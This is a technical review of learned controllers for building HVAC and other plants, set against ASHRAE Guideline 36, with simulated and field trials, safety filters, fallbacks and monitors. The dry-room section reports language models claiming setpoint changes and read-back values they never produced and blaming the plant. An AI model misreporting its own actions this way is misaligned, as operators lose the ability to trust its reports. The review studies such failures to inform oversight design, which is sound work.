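A learned controller's saving relative to Guideline 36 means more where the guideline already performs well. Savino, Razzano and colleagues (2025), in *Deploying deep reinforcement learning for low-level HVAC control in multi-zone buildings*, cite simulations by Zhang, Blum and colleagues in which Guideline 36 cut HVAC energy use in medium-sized commercial buildings by 31 percent compared with conventional rules. Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025), in *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller*, found a saving of only 3 percent. Their model of a five-zone office in Turin in July used 1,146 kWh under Guideline 36 and 1,179 kWh under sequences that ASHRAE published in 2006. But temperatures deviated more from the comfort range under Guideline 36, by a summed 14.8 °C compared with 9.9 °C under the older sequences. Razzano and colleagues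 attribute the fluctuations mainly to trim and respond.

The two savings are measured against different baselines, so they don't contradict each other. Both come from models, whereas field measurements, such as those at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, include the behaviour of real sensors and valves.

Savino and colleagues also cite a 2023 comparison by Lu, Fu and O'Neill, who found that learned controllers that choose setpoints had no clear advantage over Guideline 36 in energy or comfort. Savino and colleagues suspect that better setpoints don't always lead to better valve and damper positions, because engineers tuned the local loops for other conditions. If this result holds more widely, controllers that only issue setpoints may offer the least benefit, even though they are the easiest learned controllers to verify.

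### A neural network in charge of the air handler

Savino and colleagues used a neural network to control the equipment in a simulation of four classrooms and a corridor at the Politecnico di Torino. The real building has five rooftop units, but the researchers gave the simulation one central air handler so that they could compare the network with Guideline 36. Every 15 minutes, the network sets the fan speed, the outdoor-air and return-air dampers, and the coil valve. Guideline 36 sequences still control the terminals that serve individual rooms.

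The researchers trained two versions. One receives the temperature of every room, and the other receives only the total deviation above and below the comfort range. Both trained on a schedule with people in the building from 08:00 to 19:45. The researchers then tested them on that schedule and on two shorter ones, without retraining:

| Season and occupied hours | Guideline 36 (kWh) | Network with room temperatures | Network with totals only |
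|---|---|---|---|
| Winter, 08:00–19:45 | 30,149 | −15.9% | −14.4% |
| Winter, 14:00–19:00 | 14,815 | +3.9% | −0.4% |
| Winter, 08:00–13:00 | 16,885 | −3.8% | +0.7% |
| Summer, 08:00–19:45 | 4,047 | −17.4% | −17.3% |
| Summer, 14:00–19:00 | 1,991 | −18.9% | +9.8% |
| Summer, 08:00–13:00 | 1,143 | −16.3% | −10.4% |

Most of the winter saving disappears on the unfamiliar schedules. The second network also uses almost 10 percent more energy than Guideline 36 on summer afternoons, because it has learned to cool the building well before people arrive. Early cooling works on cool mornings but wastes energy at midday. The researchers recalibrated Guideline 36 by hand for each new schedule, which gave it an advantage over the networks.

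The winter saving on the familiar schedule also depends on the equipment. The terminals in the model warm the air with electric resistance heaters, while the air handler uses a much more efficient heat pump. The network with room temperatures warmed more of the air centrally, so the heat pump used 28 percent more electricity and the terminals 24 percent less. The saving would be smaller in a building without resistance heaters.

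The reported 17 percent saving depends partly on when Savino and colleagues stopped tuning the reward. They adjusted its weights by trial and error until the network saved about that much with acceptable temperatures and carbon dioxide levels. The test periods also included the month of weather the networks had trained on. The paper's abstract claims an improvement in temperature violations, but its results section reports a slight increase in summer, mainly in secondary spaces such as the corridor.

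Carbon dioxide levels showed the clearer improvement. In winter, levels in the Guideline 36 installation sometimes exceeded 1,600 ppm early in the day, probably because ventilation started on a fixed schedule. The networks kept levels in a narrower range. But the study evaluates the average indoor concentration, which can look acceptable even when one full classroom has too little fresh air.

Leaving the terminals under Guideline 36 preserves only some of the guideline's protection. A terminal can open its damper to maintain a room's minimum airflow, but if the network runs the fan too slowly, even a fully open damper won't deliver enough. The terminal also can't control how much of the air comes from outdoors, because the network sets the outdoor air damper.

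### From a neural network back to rules

Razzano and colleagues also trained a network to control the chilled-water temperature and an air handler's cooling valve and outdoor-air damper, while the 2006 sequences ran the fan and the terminals. Energy use was 938 kWh, 18 percent less than with Guideline 36, and the summed temperature deviations fell to 0.6 °C. About half the saving came from the fan, which the network didn't control. The network set supply-air temperatures that kept the room dampers further open, so the fan had less resistance to overcome.

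The researchers then converted the network into 22 if-then rules. They recorded its observations and commands during the simulated July and fitted a decision tree to each of its three commands. A decision tree repeatedly splits the records at a threshold, such as a supply-air temperature of 13 °C, and assigns each final group its average command. Seven of the rules set the water temperature. One of these sets it to 12 °C if the supply air is at 13 °C or above and the east room is warmer than 24 °C.

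The rules used 967 kWh, 3 percent more than the network, but the temperature deviations rose from 0.6 to 4.1 °C. A copy can therefore nearly match a controller's energy use while keeping the building much less comfortable. One rule, which sets the water to 14 °C, never applied when the rules ran the building, because their small errors had led the building through different states from those the network encountered.

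Unlike the network's weights, 22 rules can go into an ordinary building controller, and an engineer can read and question each one. For example, when the supply air is below 13 °C, the core room's damper is at most 68 percent open and the forecast for two hours ahead is at least 19 °C, the water temperature depends on the forecast for four hours ahead. The rules set the water to 12.5 °C if that forecast is above 23 °C and to 11 °C otherwise. This reverses the conventional practice of using colder water in hotter weather. The forecast may be a proxy for the time of day, since low forecasts are common early in the morning, when the system still has to cool the building down. A rule that relies on this link could fail in a different climate.

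All 22 extracted rules are method clauses. They don't specify which temperatures or airflows the building must maintain. The network's reward had no term for carbon dioxide, and ventilation depended on a minimum damper position that the researchers had set. Extracting rules makes a learned policy easier to inspect, but someone still has to supply the requirements.

### One carbon dioxide limit, several verdicts

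Shioda and colleagues provide the best example of how the choice of requirement can change the result. They simulated a four-zone office in Tokyo over five hot weekdays, 28 July to 1 August 2025, under several controllers. The baseline combined local PI loops with trim-and-respond logic adapted from Guideline 36. Another controller was a neural network trained in the simulator for 10,000 episodes on weather from the previous July. They also tested GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, which relied only on its prompt.

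| | Guideline 36-based | Trained network | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 417 kWh | 399 kWh | 388 kWh |
| Outdoor air | 69,378 kg | 73,472 kg | 63,963 kg |
| Time between 25 and 27 °C | 90.1% | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| Time at or below 1,000 ppm carbon dioxide | 97.29% | 99.98% | 94.95% |
| Cumulative exceedance of 1,000 ppm | 124.8 ppm-hours | 0.2 ppm-hours | 52.8 ppm-hours |
| Highest carbon dioxide level | 1,083 ppm | 1,007 ppm | 1,033 ppm |

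The percentages cover 200 zone-hours: four zones, five days and ten hours a day. The baseline was over the limit for 2.71 percent of that time, or 5.4 hours, and GPT-5 for 5.05 percent, or 10.1 hours. Dividing the cumulative exceedance by these times gives the average excess:

124.8 / 5.4 ≈ 23 ppm for the baseline

52.8 / 10.1 ≈ 5 ppm for GPT-5

GPT-5 therefore exceeded the limit for almost twice as long, but by much less. Which of the two did better depends on how an engineer writes the requirement. The thresholds below are invented, apart from the 1,000 and 1,050 ppm limits, which come from the study:

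| Requirement | Guideline 36-based | Trained network | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never above 1,000 ppm | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Never above 1,050 ppm | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Above 1,000 ppm at most 3 percent of the time | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| At most 100 ppm-hours above 1,000 ppm in five days | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| At most 50 ppm-hours above 1,000 ppm in the first four days | Passes | Passes | Fails |

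In signal temporal logic, the natural formula is "always at or below 1,000 ppm", whose robustness score is the margin at the worst moment. The scores are −83 for the baseline, −33 for GPT-5 and −7 for the trained network. The network exceeds the limit for only two or three minutes in 200 zone-hours, but the formula allows no exceptions, so the network fails like the other two.

The last row of the table differs from the row above because of one day. On 1 August, which was cooler and more humid, the baseline accumulated 79.2 of its 124.8 ppm-hours of exceedance, nearly all in one room, and overcooled the building to 23.2 °C. Over the other four days, its exceedance was 45.6 ppm-hours, compared with 52.3 for GPT-5. Shioda and colleagues suggest that the baseline's settings may need reassessment under different loads, and don't treat the bad day as a general weakness of Guideline 36.

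### Different instructions for each controller

The three controllers also had different carbon dioxide targets. The researchers designed the baseline's ventilation loop themselves, with a setpoint of 950 ppm, so its failure to stay below 1,000 ppm isn't a failure of a Guideline 36 clause. They prompted GPT-5 to minimise outdoor air, keep carbon dioxide at or below 1,000 ppm and never exceed 1,050 ppm. They had added the 1,050 ppm limit after preliminary runs in which GPT-5 held the level near 900 ppm. GPT-5's frequent small excursions above 1,000 ppm are close to what one would expect from the final prompt.

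The trained network was given a penalty for high concentrations instead of a limit. The reward formula penalizes a rise from 950 to 1,050 ppm in the worst room as much as an extra 2.4 kW of power use, in a system that averages about 8 kW. A larger penalty applies only above 1,100 ppm. The network nevertheless took in more outdoor air than the baseline.

The baseline's fan settings may also have exaggerated the learned controllers' savings. Its duct pressure could not fall below 250 Pa, ten times Guideline 36's default minimum. The simulated ducts may need that much pressure, but the learned controllers set the fan speed directly and had no such minimum. The fan accounts for the largest part of GPT-5's saving, as its consumption fell from 68.3 to 42.7 kWh.

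Some of the rest came from GPT-5's 8 percent lower intake of outdoor air. Shioda and colleagues didn't separate this effect, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a kilogram of hot, humid outdoor air needs 25 kJ more cooling than a kilogram of return air. The simulated chiller delivers four units of cooling per unit of electricity, so GPT-5's missing 5,415 kg saved about

5,415 × 25 / (3,600 × 4) ≈ 9 kWh

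By this estimate, a third of GPT-5's 29 kWh saving came from taking in less air than the baseline, while the trained network used 7 kWh on its additional air. With the baseline's intake, GPT-5 would have saved about 20 kWh and the trained network about 26, so the trained network would have saved more. This order holds for any value above about 16 kJ per kilogram, so the estimate doesn't have to be precise.

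Two further runs of GPT-5 gave similar results, with savings of 7.4 and 6.8 percent and carbon dioxide compliance of 93.6 and 92.7 percent. Five days of calls to the model cost about $22, or 78 cents for each kilowatt-hour saved, which is far more than electricity usually costs. A larger building or a cheaper model could lower the cost per kilowatt-hour saved.

### Valid commands and uncomfortable rooms

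Shioda and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-20b, a smaller model that a building owner can run locally. It used 5.6 percent more electricity than the baseline, and carbon dioxide stayed within the limit only 88 percent of the time, reaching 1,201 ppm. In one step, with a room at exactly 1,000 ppm, the model cut the outdoor-air damper from 55 to 5 percent open because carbon dioxide was falling. The level was falling while the damper was more than half open, and the model extrapolated that trend without accounting for the damper closing. The parser accepted the change because 5 percent is within the permitted range.

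The researchers tried to improve the model by rewarding good commands. They first considered scoring commands with the part of the trained network that estimates future reward, which takes little compute, but rejected it after a pilot in which the top-scoring command was the best one in only 5 of 10 situations. A larger check after training the model confirmed the problem. Across 470 candidate commands in 30 situations, the estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with the simulated results, yet the top-scoring command was the best one in only 7 situations. Reward varies far more between situations than between commands in the same situation, so the estimates can be accurate across situations and still rank commands poorly within each one. A safety filter that relied on a learned score would need to rank commands in the same state, which an overall correlation doesn't test.

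To train the model, they simulated every candidate to the end of the day, but 200 steps with these exact scores didn't improve its control. In a separate test without step-by-step reasoning, the model almost never predicted which of two commands would leave a room cooler or with less carbon dioxide. With reasoning, it was right about half the time. A model this poor at predicting consequences can't reliably check its own commands against a requirement.

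For real buildings, Shioda and colleagues propose an independent supervisor with a conventional fallback controller, but they didn't test one. In *ThermoLLM*, Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a simple version in a simulated five-zone office. Every 15 minutes, an OpenAI model chose a heating and a cooling setpoint for each zone. Software rejected any answer with the wrong format, a heating setpoint outside 12 to 23.25 °C, a cooling setpoint outside 23.25 to 30 °C, or a heating setpoint that wasn't below the cooling one. When an answer was rejected, fixed rules supplied the setpoints for that step.

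The fallback took over in 0.07 percent of decisions, or about once every two weeks. The rooms were outside the comfort range in 5 to 21 percent of occupied samples, depending on the city and season. The check can't prevent this because it examines only the commands. It accepts a cooling setpoint of 30 °C on a June afternoon, no matter how hot the occupied rooms are. In a Simplex architecture, the fallback would respond to the state of the building, for example by taking over when a room was about to become too warm. A low fallback rate shows that the language model follows the output format, but it is only weak evidence that the rooms are comfortable.

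### A baseline to beat and a requirement to meet

A controller can beat a baseline by a wide margin and still be unacceptable. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) compared two neural networks with a simple rule-based controller in a simulation of eight houses in Morocco. With the rule-based controller, at least one zone was outside the comfort range of 20 to 26 °C in 46.6 percent of time steps. One network reduced this to 15.4 percent and used 2.4 percent less energy. The other reduced it to 37.8 percent and used 27.6 percent less energy. Although both networks improved comfort and saved energy, they would fail almost any comfort requirement.

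Ziadi and colleagues also present a mathematical certificate that the first network keeps temperatures within the range. The theorem behind it requires every recorded temperature to lie inside the range by a margin, so the certificate can't cover the 15.4 percent of time steps in which temperatures under that network were outside the range.

Rankings can hide similar problems. Bhatt and colleagues scored controllers on energy and comfort, weighted equally, and ThermoLLM ranked first in all six combinations of city and season. But the baseline had slightly fewer comfort violations in all three June weeks. The baseline was a fixed schedule of seasonal setpoints, so the study doesn't compare ThermoLLM with Guideline 36.

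An engineer might require a learned controller to perform no worse than the baseline, but that requirement is only as strict as the baseline's tuning. In Shioda and colleagues' study, it would permit peaks of 1,083 ppm, which the baseline reached on its worst day. In the Moroccan houses, a network could meet it while letting conditions leave the comfort range more than a third of the time. The 1,000 ppm limit is a firmer standard because it doesn't depend on the baseline, but it comes from Japan's building hygiene rules, not from Guideline 36.

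None of the comparisons with Guideline 36 reports checking the learned controller against the guideline's requirement clauses. In Savino and colleagues' winter tests, for instance, the network controlled the outdoor-air damper and the heating coil, the equipment that freeze protection is meant to manage. They report energy, room temperatures and carbon dioxide, but not whether the supply air stayed above 6 °C in cold weather. A simulation already computes that temperature, so adding the check would take little extra work.

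Guideline 36 is demanding enough to be a useful performance baseline. Learned setpoints showed no clear advantage over it, and a network that outperformed it by 16 percent on one winter schedule did worse than it on another. A fairer comparison would set the limits first, tune the Guideline 36 installation until it met them, and compare energy use only among controllers that also met them. In the Tokyo office, the baseline as tuned would fail a limit of 1,050 ppm. Bringing in more outdoor air would probably correct this but use more electricity, which would increase the learned controllers' savings. Better fan settings could reduce those savings.

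## Trials on real buildings, an industrial plant and a fighter aircraft

Before a trial on physical equipment, engineers have to decide what the learned controller may do, because a bad command can damage a coil or hurt someone. Their choices show how much they rely on codified practice.

### Guideline 36 and learned control at Oak Ridge

*Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* (2024) reports three field tests in an unoccupied two-storey test building at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. One test used conventional control, another used Guideline 36's trim-and-respond and VAV terminal sequences, and the last used a reinforcement-learning controller. The researchers then repeated the comparison in a model of the building, calibrated with measurements:

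| HVAC energy saving | Field tests | Annual model |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline 36, relative to conventional control | 45% | 42% |
| Learned controller, relative to conventional control | 66% | 54% |
| Learned controller, relative to Guideline 36 | 38% | 21% |

The 38 percent follows from the two field figures above it. If conventional control uses 100 units of energy, Guideline 36 uses 55 and the learned controller uses 34, which is 38 percent less than 55. The learned controller's lead over the guideline is much smaller in the model. A model can run all three controllers on the same year of weather, but a building can run only one at a time, so differences in weather may explain part of the gap.

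Even 21 percent is better than most of the simulations in the previous section would suggest. The researchers also used measured temperatures and airflows to confirm that the Guideline 36 controls operated as the guideline specifies, so the learned controller was compared with a working installation. But an energy saving can't show whether a controller met the guideline's requirement clauses, and the building had no occupants who could report stale air.

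### A test office with four permitted actions

*Designing reinforcement learning algorithms for building HVAC control* (Guo, Ham and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in a test office at Berkeley Lab, where heated mannequins took the place of staff. The learned controller ran for nine days and a conventional controller for 22. Every 15 minutes during office hours, a neural network set the outdoor-air damper to 20 or 100 percent open and the chilled-water temperature to 6.7 or 10 °C. The fan speed and the room's setpoint were fixed. The researchers had planned to let the network vary the fan speed too. They dropped this because the larger number of combinations made training too difficult, not because an analysis of the room showed it was unnecessary.

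Every setting the network could choose was harmless in the right weather. On one hot day, the network kept the water at 10 °C although the room was getting too warm. After an hour, a separate safety algorithm moved the damper to its minimum and lowered the water temperature. The conventional controller used these same settings throughout office hours, so the safety algorithm was in effect a fallback to conventional control. Unlike a Simplex design, it waited for a severe violation instead of predicting one. Waiting an hour is tolerable when the only harm is discomfort, but a frozen coil would burst in that time.

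Guo and colleagues can't fully explain the failure. They suspect that the four days of weather they selected for training included too little heat, that the simulator rarely produced the conditions that occurred that day, or that training had not found a good policy.

On mild days the network used 16.8 percent less energy than the conventional controller by cooling the room with outdoor air and running the chiller at the higher temperature, but the conventional controller never opened the damper beyond 20 percent in office hours. Free cooling with outdoor air is a standard part of Guideline 36, so this saving is weak evidence of how the network would compare with a well-written sequence.

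### An occupied house in Indiana

In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested a learned controller in an occupied house from 23 January to 23 February 2025. The controller adjusted the thermostat of a heat pump every hour. The occupants wanted 20 °C during the day and 18 °C between midnight and 6 am.

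The controller plans how much power the heat pump and its electric backup heater will use over the next 24 hours, and keeps the planned power within fixed ranges. But the thermostat accepts only temperatures, in steps of 0.5 °C. The software therefore sends the planned indoor temperature, rounded to the nearest step, and the manufacturer's controls set the actual power. Mulayim and colleagues found that the actual power sometimes differed significantly from the plan. The limits therefore applied only to the planned power, and the manufacturer's controls protected the equipment.

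The learned controller cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9 percent compared with a constant setpoint, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 38.4 percent. Much of this saving came from keeping the house cooler, at an average of 18.3 °C, compared with 19.9 °C under the constant setpoint and a preferred average of 19.5 °C. When the researchers compared energy use at equal differences between indoor and outdoor temperature, the saving fell to 8 percent. Model predictive control, which they had tested in the same house two winters earlier, saved 11.3 percent on that measure, but the difference between the two controllers was not statistically significant.

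The occupants reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, when the controller had let the house get cold. The other two came in mid-February, when the house was at 18 °C, the temperature the occupants had asked for at that hour. A monitor that compared the temperature with their schedule would have detected no fault. Their stated preference did not fully describe what made them comfortable, much like the incomplete requirements that CERN's verification team found in PLC projects.

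The controller also changed during the trial because it updated its model of the house every midnight. Most of the model's parameters were still changing when the month ended. One of them, which represents the area through which sunshine warms the house, had become negative, so the model predicted that sunshine would cool the rooms. The controller still saved energy, but an engineer who checked it on the first day would not have checked the version running on the thirtieth.

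### A hotel system whose commands nobody carried out

*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes more elaborate limits on a system for two hotels. Since 19 September 2026, a neural network has proposed positions every five minutes for the chilled-water valves of 104 units in one of the hotels. So far it has run in shadow mode, meaning the software records the proposals while the hotel's existing control loops continue to move the valves.

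Several fixed rules stand between the network and the valves:

- A command may differ by at most 10 percentage points from the last position that any controller actually commanded.
- A dwell guard holds each position for three cycles, or 15 minutes, and ignores changes of less than 2 points.
- A state machine can promote a unit from shadow to active mode after at least five hours if the predicted rate of violations is below 40 percent. An operator can also promote it. If the measured rate reaches 60 percent, the unit returns to shadow mode.
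- The software writes to a valve only if a separate register lists the unit as live.

The rate limit is meant to prevent violent swings, a restriction that conventional sequences never needed. It is 2 percentage points per minute, far stricter than the default of 25 percent per minute in the 2016 draft of Guideline 36. At this rate, a closed valve takes at least 50 minutes to open fully, and more than two hours if the dwell time must also pass before each move. That may be too slow when a ballroom fills with people.

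The thresholds for violations, however, are very loose for a comfort requirement. They may reflect existing conditions at the hotel. In a simulation of one unit based on the hotel's records, the historical operation violated the comfort criterion 57.4 percent of the time, and the learned controller 42.3 percent.

Ali and colleagues report that the rate limit "barely engages", with a mean of 5.6 points. This is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems, because the limit measures each proposal from the last executed position, which the existing loop sets in shadow mode. The loop corrects the position every five minutes, so errors that would gradually drive a valve to the wrong place never add up. The average also hides differences between types of equipment. On fan-coil units, which the network had never trained on, its output jumped between extremes.

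The newest version of the controller learns every night from the hotel's records. In a replay of 60 days of data, an early form differed from the existing control by 49 to 90 percentage points. The researchers therefore added a penalty for departing from the network they had already deployed, and they want the median difference to stay within 5 points. The penalty uses imitation as a limit, but the controller imitates an earlier neural network rather than a codified sequence.

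Shadow operation has also helped find faults in the software around the network. At one stage, the team's tests found that 78 of the 104 units reported that they were active although the software was sending them no commands. The opposite error, a unit reporting shadow mode while it moved a valve, would have been much worse, which is a good reason for the separate register.

### Language models in a Korean dry room

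In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) let language models change setpoints on a working plant. The plant supplies a test chamber with the very dry air that factories need for moisture-sensitive production, and several research groups at the Korea Institute of Energy Research use it daily. A PLC runs commercial equipment that dries, cools and heats the air. The models were GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, and gpt-5.6-sol, a closed model.

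Every command had to pass a fixed program, the same in every run, that checks in order:

1. whether the setpoint is on the list for that run;
2. whether the value is within the permitted range;
3. whether a person has recently written to the plant;
4. whether the change satisfies the rules that the plant's software applies to all automated changes, which cover absolute limits, step size, hourly and cumulative change, and the waiting time between changes.

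The program then writes the value and reads it back. It logs every command, whether accepted or refused. Like the PLC interlock on the tank, it works the same way whichever model proposes the command.

In eight runs, the task was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C by moving a humidity setpoint between 3 and 7 percent. All eight reached that range within 21 minutes of the first accepted command. In the other six, the task was to warm the chamber by 0.6 ± 0.3 °C by moving the supply-air setpoint between 15 and 21 °C. Four of these succeeded, after about an hour. The two failed runs started on weekdays in a chamber that other users' experiments had already warmed, so the target may have been unattainable.

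The limits themselves made the temperature task harder. The chamber warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree of supply air, and the plant's rules allow a cumulative change of only 3 °C. The largest possible rise was therefore

3 × 0.15 = 0.45 °C to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 °C

so a model could enter the band but could barely reach its centre. One run ended when the model kept asking for more after it had used up its allowance, and the program refused five commands in a row.

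The program received 61 commands and refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not permitted in that run | 15 |
| Cumulative change too large | 9 |
| Step too large | 1 |

Joo and Kim gave the models the goal but not the setpoint they could use or the limits. The models had to learn both from refusals, so the 41 percent figure should not be read as a rate of dangerous commands. In 11 cases they tried to change the chilled-water temperature, as an experienced operator might have done, since the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting it together with the supply air.

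More seriously, in at least four of the 14 runs, a model reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one, it issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. When it detected that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. Depending on the run, 24 to 68 percent of GLM-5.2's factual claims were unsupported by the evidence it had at the time, compared with 4 to 19 percent for gpt-5.6-sol. A monitor therefore has to use the log of executed commands, because a trace built from the model's reports would include events that never happened.

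Better information helped the models, but not enough for them to replace the fixed program. In a separate test on recorded data, Joo and Kim gave four models a description of the plant about 45,000 characters long. The share of trials in which the models avoided the most tempting misreading rose from 60.5 to 80.2 percent, so they still made it in about one trial in five.

### Whether language models should only give advice

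A month before the dry-room paper, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, argued for a more limited role for language models. They reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and March 2026, and classified none as ready for industry, three as nearly ready and 63 as research only. Four studies included a pilot, and none reported sustained operation. They proposed using language models to tidy up sensor names, answer operators' questions from manuals, help build energy models and explain a conventional controller's actions, with a person in the loop. Ali and colleagues draw on this review in their plan for a language model that would report and assist in their hotels but never issue valve commands.

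Almost half of the papers in the review concern energy modelling, where the language model does not control any equipment, so the 63 studies do not amount to 63 failed controllers. The review's cut-off date also excludes the dry-room runs and the newest models. The review favours keeping language models advisory mainly because evidence is missing. Fourteen runs of a few hours each, on one plant and with one permitted setpoint at a time, supply only a little of that evidence.

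The dry-room results also weaken the assumption that advising is safer than controlling. The fixed program limited what the models did, whether or not their statements were true, but an adviser has no such protection. If an operator asks whether the supply air has been turned up and the model wrongly says yes, the operator may turn up something else to compensate, and no range check will block the change, because a person gave the command. A model with write access to one setpoint and a 3 °C allowance may therefore be less risky than one that explains alarms to a tired operator at night. An advisory system's statements need to be checked against the log, just as a controlling system's commands need to be checked against limits.

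### A safety filter on a fighter aircraft

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a safety filter on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified to try out new flight control software. The flights took place between 9 and 20 September 2024 at Edwards Air Force Base. An AI system can fly the aircraft, but a human pilot flew all of these tests, with instructions to try to break the limits.

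The filter, called Guardrails, builds on control barrier functions but doesn't search for the nearest safe command. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft now began a backup manoeuvre, a level turn of 180 degrees. The smallest margin to any limit along that predicted path sets a number λ between 0 and 1, and the aircraft receives

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

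Far from every limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At a limit, λ is 1 and the backup takes over. When λ is 0.6, the aircraft receives a command of 0.8 g if the pilot pushes the nose down with a 0.5 g command and the backup commands 1 g.

The tests covered three kinds of limit, at first separately and then in combination:

| Limit | Manoeuvre | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor between 0.2 and 4 g | Pilot pulls hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits; measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
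| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Pilot tries to climb through the ceiling, then descend through the floor | No violation, but the aircraft bobbed up and down near the limits |
| Geofence, a boundary on the map | Pilot flies straight at it, then rolls towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned and flew parallel to the boundary |

In one combined test, the aircraft banked to 75 degrees to stay clear of the geofence while the pilot descended towards the altitude floor. By the earlier formula for level turns, holding altitude at that bank takes 1/cos 75° ≈ 3.9 g, just under the 4 g limit. With slightly less room to turn, the filter could not have kept the aircraft within the geofence, altitude and g limits, so it has to act early.

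Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes. That is correct if the requirement applies to the load factor the filter commands, but a monitor on the measured load factor would have recorded violations, because the real aircraft overshot the commanded load. The model assumes that the aircraft approaches a commanded load smoothly and never overshoots, so limiting the command should be enough. It also treats the aircraft as a single point in still air, with the nose always aligned with the direction of flight. The mathematical guarantee holds for that model, and the flights tested how well it carries over to the real aircraft.

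The team deliberately accepted the bobbing near the altitude limits so that the pilot would keep some authority. A filter that took control more firmly would have smoothed the motion. The FAA set a similar condition for airliners, that protections must leave the pilot enough room to manoeuvre. Near the altitude floor, the filter also became active well before it needed to.

During some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. None of the limits covered this, and the model omits changes in airspeed. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack. The normal law of the Airbus A330 has limited both for decades. Its numbers would be wrong for a fighter, but comparing the quantities it limits with those limited on the fighter could have revealed the gap before the first flight.

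The proof behind the filter does not depend on who gives the commands, so in principle it covers a neural network as well as a pilot. Pilots are also good at challenging the filter, since they know which manoeuvres are dangerous. But a neural network might reverse its commands 20 times a second, faster than a pilot can move the stick, and this could cause vibrations and delays that the simple model omits. The September 2024 flights therefore support using the filter with an AI system only for commands that resemble a pilot's.

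### Where the limits came from

In most of these trials, the limits came from the equipment or from people at the site:

| Trial | Limit | Source | How often it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test office | Four combinations of damper position and water temperature | Researchers, to make training feasible | At every decision |
| Test office | Return to conventional settings | Researchers' safety algorithm | After an hour on a hot day |
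| House | Setpoints in steps of 0.5 °C | Thermostat | Every hour |
| Hotel | Valve commands within 10 points of the last position | System's designers | Rarely, and only on proposals |
| Dry room | One permitted setpoint per run | Researchers | 15 refusals |
| Dry room | Cumulative change of 3 °C | Plant's own software | 9 refusals |
| F-16 | Load factor, altitude and geofence | Test team | Whenever the pilot approached a limit |

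Published standards appear in other roles. At Oak Ridge, the learned controller was compared with Guideline 36. In the hotels, Ali and colleagues use ASHRAE's Guideline 14, a standard method for measuring energy savings, to calculate how much the controller has saved, but they set the valve limits themselves. The trials come closest to using codified practice as a safeguard when conventional control takes over after the learned controller fails, as in the test office, or stays in use until the learned controller has qualified, as in the hotel.

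Local limits make sense because no committee could have known that 3 to 7 percent is the right range for one humidity setpoint in one Korean dry room. Guideline 36 leaves the maximum duct pressure to the engineers on site for the same reason. A range is also easy to enforce with a few lines of code.

Most of these limits have the drawback that they restrict the command and not its effect. The test office's menu, the hotel's rate limit and the dry room's ranges all allow a series of individually acceptable commands that leave the occupants too hot. Only the test office's safety algorithm and the F-16's filter responded to the state of the plant. The requirement clauses of a published sequence apply to effects, such as minimum outdoor air or a supply temperature of at least 6 °C. They would complement local ranges well, and a monitor could check them using sensors that many buildings already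 have.

### What a short trial can establish

Khabbazi (2025), a review of 104 papers on field demonstrations in buildings, recommends better experiment protocols. The choice of days can change a trial's result. In the test office, the network failed on one of the two hot days, so a trial that covered only the seven mild days under learned control would have shown no failure.

Energy savings take weeks to measure because the weather and the occupants vary. Ali and colleagues calculate that with their method, measuring a 10 percent saving to within 5 percentage points takes about four weeks, with only 68 percent confidence. Because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of days, measuring a saving half as large with the same relative precision takes four times as long, or about four months. The wide interval from the house in Indiana, based on 23 usable days of learned control,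 fits this estimate.

Rare violations are harder. If a controller has a constant chance p of failing in each run, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The eight successful dew-point runs in the dry room are compatible, at the 95 percent level, with any failure rate up to the value that satisfies

(1 − p)⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.31

Eight successes in eight runs thus can't rule out a failure rate of almost one in three. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 runs without a failure, under conditions like those of later use. Weather makes the problem worse because it causes failures to cluster. If a controller mishandles only the coldest night of the year, eleven out of twelve month-long trials will miss it.

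A short trial is much more informative about whether a limit works, as long as the limit is tested. With one hard pull on the stick, the F-16 pilot disproved the assumption that the load factor never overshoots, instead of waiting for a dangerous situation to arise by chance. In the dry room, the models' commands tested the list of permitted setpoints and the cumulative limit because the models had no information about the rules. But nobody sent the plant a command during any of the runs, so the check for recent human action had nothing to detect. An operator could have tested that check in a few minutes by changing a setpoint while a model was running.

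## Faults and accidents traced to the reference itself

A limit can work exactly as written and still be wrong. Field reports on Guideline 36 and investigations of three aircraft accidents show four kinds of failure in references: a missing clause, a wrong assumption about the plant, bad sensor data, and operation in the wrong mode. Any of them can lead an engineer to accept a harmful learned controller or reject a safe one.

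### A library that didn't fit the guideline

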